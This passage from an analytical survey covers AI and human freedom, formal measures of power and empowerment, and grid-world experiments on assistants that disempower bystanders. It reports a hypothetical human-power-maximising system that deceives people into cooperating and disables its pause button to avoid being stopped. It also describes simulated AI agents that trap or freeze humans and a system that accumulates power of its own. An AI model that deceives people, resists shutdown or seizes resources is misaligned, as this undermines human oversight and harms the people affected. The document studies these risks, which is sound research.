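Pettit's theory seems to allow for built-in limits of this kind. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts that an internal limit can prevent domination if it disables someone, as a phobia does. So a benevolent system that was unable to close people's bank accounts without cause might leave them free, while one that could do so but always chose not to would dominate them. The two might look the same from outside for years. If the company that built the system could remove the limit, the company would have the power instead.

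Other philosophers deny that unused power makes anyone less free. If freedom is only the absence of interference, as Berlin thought, then a benevolent system that never interferes leaves people as free as they were. On this view, they should worry only about whether the system will stay benevolent.

Simpson argues that Pettit's alternative would make everyone unfree. He imagines a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. The villagers have all come to reject the caste system, and none of them would consider hurting him. Still, they could band together and attack him, and only their own convictions stop them. Simpson argues that if a kind master's goodwill does not make his slave free, the villagers' goodwill cannot make the Dalit free. Finding protectors would not make him free either, because the protectors could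 also band together against him.

Pettit and Frank Lovett reject this conclusion. As Pettit explains, the villagers do not have the power to attack as a group, although they might form a group that does. But if each customer in a café full of racists knew that the others would back him when he told someone to get out, those customers would already dominate anyone they could drive out.

This reply also limits Sparrow's argument. A single superintelligence would need no accomplices, so it would have power over people from the start. But thousands of separate AI systems, none of which could overpower people alone, would be more like the villagers, and would dominate people only if they knew they could rely on one another.

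Some republicans give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference. If the size of the risk matters, a reliably benevolent system threatens freedom less than an unpredictable one. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, their reply to Simpson, Lovett and Pettit apply probability to the existence of the power to dominate, and want societies to make it as likely as possible that nobody has it. For Pettit, a low chance that the power will be used makes people's position less worrying but doesn't make them free. A slave with a reliably kind master has less to fear than one with a bad-tempered master, but still has a reason to want slavery abolished.

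Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that this would always be bad. In one of Luck's examples, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A superintelligence that cannot act against humanity's interests lets the attack happen, whereas one that can do so stops it. Luck thinks the second future is better, although people in it are less free. Parents similarly have power over their children that the children cannot control, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

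Luck also observes that Sparrow's reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since a perfectly good God could interfere in their lives too. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to explain why a benevolent superintelligence would be different. One answer is that God, as Luck describes him, is good by definition, while a superintelligence would be good only if its designers had succeeded, and people might have no way to check whether they had. In the story about the aliens, we know that the system is right to intervene, but the people it stopped would presumably disagree. Children also grow up, whereas people might never outgrow their dependence on a superintelligence.

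Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have good reason to become AI's pets, as long as they recognise what they are giving up. Both accept that even a benevolent superintelligence would leave people less free, but they disagree about whether that is reason enough not to want one.

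## Measuring options, and testing whether two agents' options conflict

An AI system could reduce what people can do by pursuing its own goals in a world it shares with them, even if it doesn't control anyone. Researchers have studied this possibility mathematically since 2019. They define how much an agent can do in a given situation, then work out what happens to that amount when a second agent acts in the same environment.

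### An average over possible goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed the definition of power to act that most later work builds on. Researchers write it as POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word. An agent's POWER is how well it could do from where it is, averaged over many goals it might have. Having money raises an agent's POWER because money helps with most goals, while being locked in a cell lowers it.

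The theory treats the world as a set of states, such as positions on a board. At each step the agent takes an action, which settles the next state or the chances of reaching various states. A goal is a reward function, R, which gives every state a number. The POWER of an agent in state s is then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards under the goal R. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.1, rewards beyond the next step count for little, but if γ is 0.99, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 60% of its value. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. E is the average over goals, weighted by a probability distribution that the researcher has to choose. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts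 the total into an amount per step, so an agent that could get a reward of 0.7 at every later step has a POWER of 0.7.

Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay in whichever it prefers, its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but has to come straight back each time, its POWER is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

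Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER. This is only a tendency because the result depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal an agent could have were to sit in a cell, the cell would give it the most POWER. But whenever a distribution gives more POWER to the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards between states produces a distribution that gives more to the state with more options. Across all such rearrangements, the state with more options therefore has the greater POWER at least as often as the other state.

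This way of counting options depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing a system's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the system can wander through but never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. By the same mathematics, most goals would favour entering Dreamland over keeping real options open. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then the number of states would no longer measure how much an agent can do.

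POWER also depends on assumptions about what agents want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose a council will give you one of ten flats by lottery, and you can choose which of two offices runs it. The first office lets you strike one flat off the list, then picks from the other nine with equal probability. The second draws one ticket from a pool with three tickets for a flat of your choice and one for each of the others. If you would be happy anywhere except in one awful flat, the first office is better, because you can rule that flat out, while the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of getting it. If only one of the ten would make you happy, the second office is better, because it gives you a 1 in 4 chance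 of that flat instead of 1 in 9.

POWER ranks the offices once someone chooses a distribution of goals. If each flat's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the second office scores 0.57 and the first 0.55. If most people were easy to please, the order would reverse.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, adds that POWER mixes control with luck. The agent stuck in one state scores 1/2 although it controls nothing. If every state were worth at least 0.9, the same agent would score at least 0.9. A POWER score therefore has to be compared with what the agent would get if it had no choice.

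### Three paintings and a mural

In a single choice with no later steps, POWER is the average value of the best available option. If n options have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average. This is because the n values divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest value. The average is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each further option adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds under 0.01.

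Suppose a person may take one of three paintings, and their favourite is worth 3/4 to them on average. Now suppose an AI system chooses first and takes its own favourite. If its tastes are unrelated to the person's, it is equally likely to take the person's first, second or third choice, and the better of the remaining two is worth 2/3 on average. If its tastes are identical to the person's, it always takes the person's favourite, leaving them the second best of the three, which is worth 1/2 on average.

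Now suppose the AI system chooses one of three designs for a mural that it and the person will both see every day. If their tastes are identical, the system picks the person's favourite, and the person gets 3/4. If their tastes are unrelated, the person effectively gets a random design, worth 1/2.

| Tastes | Person's average result with paintings | Person's average result with a mural |
|---|---|---|
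| Identical | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Unrelated | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Opposite | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The AI system gets 3/4 in every case. Similar tastes hurt the person when each party takes something for itself, but help when both have to live with the same outcome. Saying that an AI system "wants what people want" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the system shares the person's goal and wants the person to have the best painting, or that it shares only the person's taste and wants the best painting for itself, which makes it the worst rival the person could have.

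A person who loses one option loses less POWER when there are many others. With a hundred paintings instead of three, a first chooser with identical tastes would reduce the person's POWER by only about 0.01, and one with unrelated tastes by about 0.0001.

### When both sides can respond

In these examples, the AI system moves first and the person then chooses the best remaining option. If both act at once, what each can achieve depends on what the other does, so a definition of POWER needs an assumption about the other's behaviour.

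Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, measures a player's POWER by how well they could do with the best possible reply to everyone else's current strategies. In chess, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, with a draw counted as a win for Black. When two beginners play, each makes mistakes that a perfect opponent could exploit, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. They cannot both win, but each could win if the other kept playing the same way. If both played perfectly, the total would fall to 0.

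Stavrianos proves a general version of this for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Two players have more POWER between them when they play badly, because each player's POWER depends on how the other plays. If one of two beginners takes lessons, her own POWER stays the same, but her opponent's falls because he can no longer count on her mistakes. Similarly, people could lose POWER as AI systems improve.

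The theorem covers only games of pure conflict. Stavrianos suspects that if all players had identical rewards, their total POWER would be as high as possible. The follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes that POWER becomes scarcer as players' goals diverge. Testing this requires a measure of how far apart goals are in a given game, and the follow-up tries several without settling on one.

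### Two agents on a grid

Most people's goals are neither identical to those of an AI system nor opposed to them. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied such cases with computer experiments in which two simple programs moved around a grid, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system.

The smallest grid had three rows of three cells. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, so there were 81 joint states, or combinations of positions. The agents could share a cell, and neither could block the other. Each agent's reward function gave every joint state a random value between 0 and 1.

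The human agent first learned the best way to pursue its goal while the AI agent moved at random, like part of the environment. The experimenters then froze the human agent's policy, the rule that fixed its move in each state, because they expected powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. Next, they trained the AI agent to do as well as possible against the frozen policy. They repeated this for many pairs of goals and averaged each agent's results from every starting state.

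When the two agents had identical goals, they always received the same reward at the same time, so their POWER was necessarily equal in every state, a correlation of 1. The human agent had slightly more POWER with the AI agent in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914). The centre is the best position on the grid because every other cell is within two steps, and the AI agent could make better use of it.

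More surprisingly, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were independent, meaning that one agent's rewards could not be used to predict the other's. The human agent had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner, and it lost POWER as the AI agent moved to better positions. The AI agent's own POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was. Harris and simonsdsuo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that the agents' interests in having options conflicted although their goals did not.

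The experimenters also mixed the two conditions, giving the agents identical goals in some runs and independent goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero only when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. So on this grid, the agents' options conflicted unless their goals were somewhat similar.

A larger grid, a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, gave similar results. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99). The experimenters then barred the agents from sharing a cell, which left 930 joint states and allowed one agent to block the other's path.

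This rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, and the correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents lost options when they stood next to each other, so they now had a shared interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents, the conflict grew, and the correlation strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI agent had the most POWER when it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor in the corner of the maze. Agents that hardly looked ahead gained nothing from setting a trap, and the advantage appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

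### Why the grid results may not carry over

A negative correlation shows that positions better for one agent tended to be worse for the other, but not how much either agent lost. In one comparison from the maze, before the blocking rule was added, the short-sighted human agent's POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and only about 4% lower, at 0.653, when the AI agent stood at a junction and had more options.

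Much of the conflict also came from how the experimenters defined the agents' goals. Rewards depended on both agents' positions together, so whenever the AI agent moved, every cell changed in value for the human agent. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that the agents affected each other in this way even when neither could block the other. If each agent had been rewarded only for its own position, then without the blocking rule neither agent's position would have mattered to the other, and the correlation would have been zero.

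This may also explain the trap in the corridor. The AI agent had no use for the human agent's cell, but its rewards depended on where the human agent was, so it could get more reward by keeping the human agent in a convenient place. A real AI system would have such an incentive only if its goal depended on what people did. Many goals do to some extent, but few are as sensitive to others' every move as the goals in the experiment.

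Agents with identical goals were in perfect harmony for the same reason. Both wanted the same joint outcome, as with the mural. If each had instead wanted the best cell for itself, their tastes would still have been identical, but they would have competed for that cell once they could no longer share it. So the experiment does not show that people would be safe with AI systems that had humanlike desires.

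The design also made the AI agent dominant from the start. The AI agent trained against a human agent that could no longer change, while the human agent had trained alongside an agent that moved at random. The human agent's POWER score therefore measured how well its existing behaviour worked against the trained AI agent, which may be much lower than the score it could have achieved by adapting. Under Stavrianos's definition, which is based on the best possible reply, the human agent would have scored at least as well and perhaps better.

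A simulated human whose strategy is fixed may be a fair model of people facing a system that learns thousands of times faster than they do, but it is a poor model of people during a slower change, when they can notice what is happening, learn new strategies, make agreements and pass laws. The agents on the grid also could not trade or make promises, although two parties with unrelated goals can often both gain from a deal.

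The results also varied with what the AI agent did while the human agent was learning. In the published experiments, the AI agent moved at random. Harris and simonsdsuo report that in early tests where the AI agent followed a fixed rule instead, the human agent was usually easier to exploit later. They describe their evidence as anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of experiments, well short of a systematic study. Gladstone AI, the company where they did the work, released the code and some results so that others could repeat and extend the experiments.

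Finally, the worlds were tiny. With nine cells, or even 31, the two agents could hardly avoid affecting each other. The example of the hundred paintings suggests that conflict could be much milder in a world with more room, if the AI system takes only a few paintings.

### What later work has changed

Later researchers have tried to avoid both choosing a distribution of goals and treating the human as fixed. Oberman starts from a ranking that needs no assumptions about goals. One situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if the agent can bring about every future from the first that it could from the second. This leaves many situations unranked, such as being rich but housebound and being poor but able to travel. POWER is one way to turn the ranking into a number. Other measures that preserve the ranking order two situations the same way as POWER when one includes all the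 futures of the other, but may order them differently otherwise. So a finding that people have lost options, and gained none, does not depend on which of these measures we use.

Oberman defines the power of a person dealing with an AI system as what that person can guarantee whatever messages the system sends. If we apply this definition to the paintings, the system's tastes no longer matter. Someone who chooses second can guarantee only their second-favourite painting, even if the system would not have taken their favourite. With the mural, they can guarantee only their least favourite design. Oberman presents this definition as a mathematical version of Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will.

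One drawback of a worst-case measure is that it counts options as lost even if nobody has any reason to take them away. Two related papers instead measure how likely people are to reach their goals in practice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) distinguishes what people can achieve from what they expect to achieve, since they may be wrong about how others will behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses a model of how people behave when they pursue different goals. In principle, such a model could include people who adapt to AI systems, which Harris and simonsdsuo's model could not. Other measures are based on how much information an agent's actions carry about later states, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that these can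 favour options that do not help people reach their goals.

None of this work establishes that independent goals normally lead to conflict. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others. In 2025 Tarsney still listed this as an open question, and gave an example without conflict in which some friends are ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that if any of them asked for different toppings, the others would agree. Each can therefore bring about any outcome, so they all have complete power at once.

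Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, as in a contested decision. But even a system that always deferred to its user could cause a conflict, because the user may want something different from what someone else wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem.

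## How an assistant that helps one person can limit another

An AI system can take options away from other people even if it does exactly what its user wants. Suppose a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the office's only two meeting rooms so that the manager always has somewhere to meet. The rest of the team can then never find a room. The assistant isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and it may have no information about the team. The example is adapted from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, in which Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner tested how often assistants cause such losses in small simulated worlds. To do this, they needed a way to measure each person's influence without knowing what that person wanted.

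### Influence in bits

They used a version of *empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. POWER averages over many possible goals, whereas empowerment involves no goals. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions, A, and the later state of its environment, S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the agent did. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin.

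Suppose a woman in a lift is equally likely to press any of four buttons. If each button goes to a different floor, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will get out, and has none after seeing which button she pressed. Her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons go to one floor and two to another, her empowerment is 1 bit. If all four go to the same floor, it is 0.

Her empowerment is also 0 if the lift goes to a random floor whatever she presses. She could end up on any of the four floors, but only differences made by her own actions count. For the same reason, if a porter always sent the lift where he thought she wanted to go, her empowerment would be 0 even if he always guessed right.

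In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea of empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do. The measure depends only on actions and outcomes, so it applies equally to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium.

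Strictly, an agent's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between its actions and their outcomes, across all the ways it could choose those actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why the maximum matters. If 99 of a lift's 100 buttons go to one floor and the last goes to another, a passenger can choose between two floors, so her empowerment is 1 bit. But if she is equally likely to press any button, the mutual information is less than 0.1 bits, because she rarely presses the one for the other floor. Yang and colleagues used the simpler version, which takes the probabilities of the actions as given, so their figures may understate the influence of someone with a few important options among many trivial ones.

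Engineers can also train an assistant to raise its user's empowerment, so that it helps without guessing the user's goals. This works for language models as well as simulated robots. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that completes a programmer's code only as far as the next part is predictable, so it writes the routine passages and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. But this training doesn't account for the assistant's effects on anyone except its user.

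### The user and the bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards their own goal cell, and when either reaches it, they get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant can move boxes to clear or block their paths. The experimenters trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach their current goal. The training did not take the bystander's empowerment into account.

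To find out what an assistant did to the bystander, the experimenters ran the same world again with an assistant that acted at random. The bystander's disempowerment is the difference between the two results:

D = (bystander's empowerment with the random assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

Each term is the sum of the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with less weight on later steps. If D is positive, the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

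The paper also proves a theorem about when this will happen. It defines trade-off actions as those that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would do. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the random one, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, for a total loss of at least 3 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does differently restores at most 2 bits, the bystander must end up with less empowerment than with the random assistant.

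This result follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that the losses outweigh the gains. But the theorem does not assume that the assistant aims to harm the bystander, or even has information about them. The result also depends on the assistant taking opportunities to help the user at the bystander's expense, not just on those opportunities existing. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained assistants do this.

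### Four hundred grids

The experimenters generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. The weakest assistant had a body on the grid and could only push boxes next to it. The next could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

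| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment was sometimes less common when assistants could do more. Among assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box instead of only nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that happens to hurt the bystander.

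The assistant's objective mattered most when its abilities were greatest. The gap between the objectives was 69 percentage points for the assistant that could freeze the bystander, but small enough to be due to chance for the two weaker assistants on the same layouts.

The percentages show how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. If the experimenters counted every fall, as their definition implies, an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would produce a fall in roughly half of the layouts. The rates between 43% and 61% are therefore weak evidence that those assistants tended to disempower the bystander, though the 96% rate is strong evidence. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander usually had at least as much empowerment as with the random assistant.

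### How the assistants got in the way

Yang and colleagues also watched sample runs from the layouts with the most disempowerment, and found a different cause at each level of ability. The assistant that could only push sometimes moved boxes towards the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, and it then stood on the goal cell for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to get there. This happened only when the assistant was trained to raise the user's empowerment. An assistant helping the user reach a particular cell had less reason to stop elsewhere.

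The assistant that could also pull boxes rearranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. It did this in only some training runs, so chance played some part.

The assistant that could move any box disempowered the bystander by leaving one in place. In the sample layout, the bystander started in a corner with a box blocking the way out. The user's goals never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had nothing to gain by moving the box and left the bystander trapped.

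Whether this is a loss depends on the comparison. The random assistant moved boxes aimlessly and would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. If the experimenters had compared the trained assistant with no assistant, the bystander would have been just as stuck in both cases, and D would have been zero. The percentages include both cases where the assistant trapped the bystander and cases like this one, where it only failed to help.

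The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The experimenters think that an assistant trained to help with the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its work, and froze the bystander to stop the noise. Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment had less reason to stop these movements, because their training score already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

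The comparison with a random assistant may also help explain why the lowest rate in the table, 27%, came from assistants with the most power over the bystander. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably do so sometimes, which makes it easier to outperform.

### Adding the bystander's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 new layouts, where the user and bystander each had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%). The same user-only objective had produced rates of 27% to 56% in the earlier layouts, so the rate depends heavily on which layouts the experimenters choose.

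The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also got more reward than before, but the user got significantly less. A company that sold personal assistants might not want this trade-off, since only the user pays for the assistant.

A sum also doesn't reflect how empowerment is divided. An assistant that maximised the sum would give the user 4 bits of empowerment and the bystander none (a total of 4) rather than give each of them 1.9 (a total of 3.8). Weights could correct this, but Yang and colleagues point out that the mathematics doesn't determine whose empowerment should count for more. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them was able to do.

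### Human power as a system's own goal

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a more ambitious objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. An AI system's only goal would be to increase the power of everyone it affects, with special weight on those who have the least.

They don't use empowerment because it doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. If someone rewires the lift so that every button goes to a different floor from the one on its label, the woman's empowerment is still 2 bits, but she will never reach the floor she wants as long as she trusts the labels. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that a related measure, of how much people's behaviour reveals about their goals, has the same flaw.

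Heitzig and Potham instead start from the probability, V, that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. The person's power, W, combines these probabilities over all the goals they might have:

W = log₂ (sum of V² over possible goals)

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal gives more weight to reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that gives a person a half chance of reaching any of four goals is worth 0. The system needs a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal anyone has.

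The system then combines everyone's power into a score for the present moment:

U = −(sum of 2^(−ξW) over people)^η

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the system avoids inequality between people, and η (eta), which is greater than 1, discourages it from sacrificing people's power at one time for their power at another. The system is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total of U over time, but it doesn't always choose the best one, in case the formula leaves out something important.

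If ξ is 1, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−W), which is 1 for someone with no power, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/4 for someone with 2 bits. Suppose two people each have 1 bit, a choice between two options, so the penalties total 1. If the system takes away one person's choice, that person's penalty alone rises to 1. The other person's penalty stays above zero however many options they gain, so the total is always worse than before. Under a simple sum of bits, the exchange would count as an improvement once the second person had more than 2 bits.

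This protection fails when more people gain. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a total penalty of 1.5. If taking away one person's last choice would give the other two 3 bits each, the penalty would fall to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so the objective favors doing it. In their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection is certain only if no more than 2^ξ − 1 people gain, or one person if ξ is 1. To protect someone's last choice against gains to everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33. At that setting, the system would devote almost all its effort to whoever had the least power.

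The formula also does not always favour equal shares. If a person's power in bits rises in proportion to their money, the system splits a sum of money equally between two people. But if power rises with the square of the money, the system can do better by giving everything to one of them. This matters because economies of scale are common. For example, a whole factory may give its owner far more options than two people would get from half a factory each.

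### What such a system might do

Heitzig and Potham predict some attractive behaviour. The system would label its buttons and keep its promises, because people can achieve more when they know how it will respond. It would avoid overwhelming people with options, and would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, in case the person gave the order by mistake.

In their one published experiment, a simulated robot shared a grid with a person who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The experiment could not test the part of the formula that keeps gains for some people from coming at the expense of others, because there was only one person on the grid.

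A less reassuring prediction is that the system might deceive people if that helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two people must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of success. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. The system can therefore get both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will defect. This gives a better score than either outcome in which both people have correct beliefs and do what is best for themselves.

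The system might also gain more power than the people it serves. In another example, it opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on a few, and only the system can read the rest. It hands over the switches people can use and keeps the others, because handing them over would take time and help nobody. People end up with more power than before but a shrinking share of the total, which is relative disempowerment. The formula contains no term for the system's own power, so it doesn't prevent this. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing too.

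The system may also resist being switched off. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed it could never help again. In one simulation in the later paper, it also disabled the pause button once the chance that the person would press it at any step exceeded about 1 in 11. People would then lose the button when they were most likely to use it. The system would be acting on its own estimate of how much it helps them, and they might want to stop it because of that estimate.

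The score depends on what the system will do, so a system that had the power to stop anyone from reaching their goals, but never used it, could score well. On Pettit's account, that system would still dominate people. Its promises would reduce this problem only if they were binding.

All these predictions assume that the system has an accurate model of people and a sensible list of their possible goals. If the list contained a thousand goals about choosing wallpaper and only one about leaving a job, a system could raise its score by giving people more wallpaper to choose from. Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach and for tests with real people. They have shown that a system could treat human power as its goal, but not yet that this would make people safer.

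### From grids to societies

The experiments by Yang and colleagues in small simulated grid worlds show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without having a hostile goal or being trained to take anything from them. By changing the objective while keeping the layout fixed, the experimenters also showed that the objective made the difference in the freezing case. This would be much harder to establish in a real office, where the people, the software and the rooms all change at once. The grid worlds also provide a counterexample to the idea that a more capable assistant is always worse for everyone else.

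The simulation results cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere. The program that generated the 400 layouts started the user in a tight spot surrounded by boxes, so that the assistant always had something to do. The experimenters also measured empowerment only three steps ahead, so if a bystander lost access to something ten steps away, the measure would not have counted the loss until the bystander moved closer to it.

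As in Harris and simonsdsuo's experiments, the worlds were tiny and the simulated people could not adapt. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* lists bystanders who adapt as a question for future work. Real bystanders may also have assistants of their own, which could protect them or make the competition for meeting rooms worse.

The grids may make the problem look milder than it is. Each grid had only one assistant, whereas a large company might have thousands that each make life slightly harder for people they don't serve. No single assistant would cause a loss big enough for anyone to complain about. The assistants on the grids also didn't use up any resources. A bystander could use a cell again once the assistant left it, but people can't get back the fuel a system has burned.

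## Competition for land, energy and other resources

Fuel that an AI system burns is unavailable to everyone else, whoever owns the system and whatever its goal. Bales argues from effects like this that AI systems could disempower humans. A system that seeks power to act will probably gather money, land, factories and energy, because they help with most goals. Others lose out if the system steals these resources, which it might do where stealing is easier than producing them. They can also lose out if the system acquires resources honestly, when the supply is limited and the system takes them first. For example, a country has a limited number of good sites for a dam.

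People can also lose out because of how an AI system uses the resources it has. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever changes the physical world usually changes the conditions in which others live. Someone who plants trees or poisons a forest "decides possibilities and burdens for generations to follow". A system that dammed a river would decide whether the villages downstream could fish, even if it had bought the site fairly and had no dealings with the villagers.

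This argument doesn't require the system to control anyone, so it applies even to systems outside the Goldilocks zone, which are so capable that they don't need people's labour and aren't threatened by their resistance. Such a system might still have a use for the river, even though it would have no reason to give the villagers orders.

### Modest goals and broad ones

How many resources a system takes depends largely on its goal. Bales compares two systems that trade stocks. One has to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade, which requires some data and a little computing time. The other has to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. Because that goal is broadly scoped, the system could always use another data centre and another power station to run it.

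Suppose a region has 100 units of land and energy, and people need 20 of them to live decently. A system with a modest goal that uses 5 units leaves more than enough for people. A system with a broadly-scoped goal would gain something from every unit. If it could easily take them all, and its goal did not include people's welfare, it would have a reason to leave people nothing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to human bodies, writing that people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have goals that broad.

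Even a task with a limited scope may not be a narrow goal. Suppose a system has to keep a hospital's lights on tonight, using backup generators that each have an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing. With five generators, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 100,000. A sixth would reduce it to 1 in a million. Most people would stop at five or sooner, but a system that cared about every tiny improvement in its chance of success would keep adding generators for as long as it could. Bales, who takes this point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, therefore counts a goal as narrow only if the system ignores such tiny improvements.

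Modest systems can also be a problem if there are enough of them. Bales compares them to locusts, which eat little individually but can strip a whole area of vegetation. If each system takes 5 of the 100 units, sixteen systems leave people the 20 they need, but seventeen leave them only 15. Removing any one system would then solve the problem, so it would be hard to say which of them caused it.

People might get little warning before they run short. If a region has 100 units of a resource, each AI system needs 5, and the number of systems doubles every year from one, people still have 60 units after three years and 20 after four. After five years there are 32 systems, which need 160 units, more than the region has. People would never run short if the supply also doubled every year, which is conceivable for energy, at least for a while, but not for land.

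Bales means systems outside human control. If people owned all seventeen, they could agree on a limit, as countries do when they set fishing quotas. But each owner would get the full benefit of an extra system and bear only part of the shortage, so they might not agree in time.

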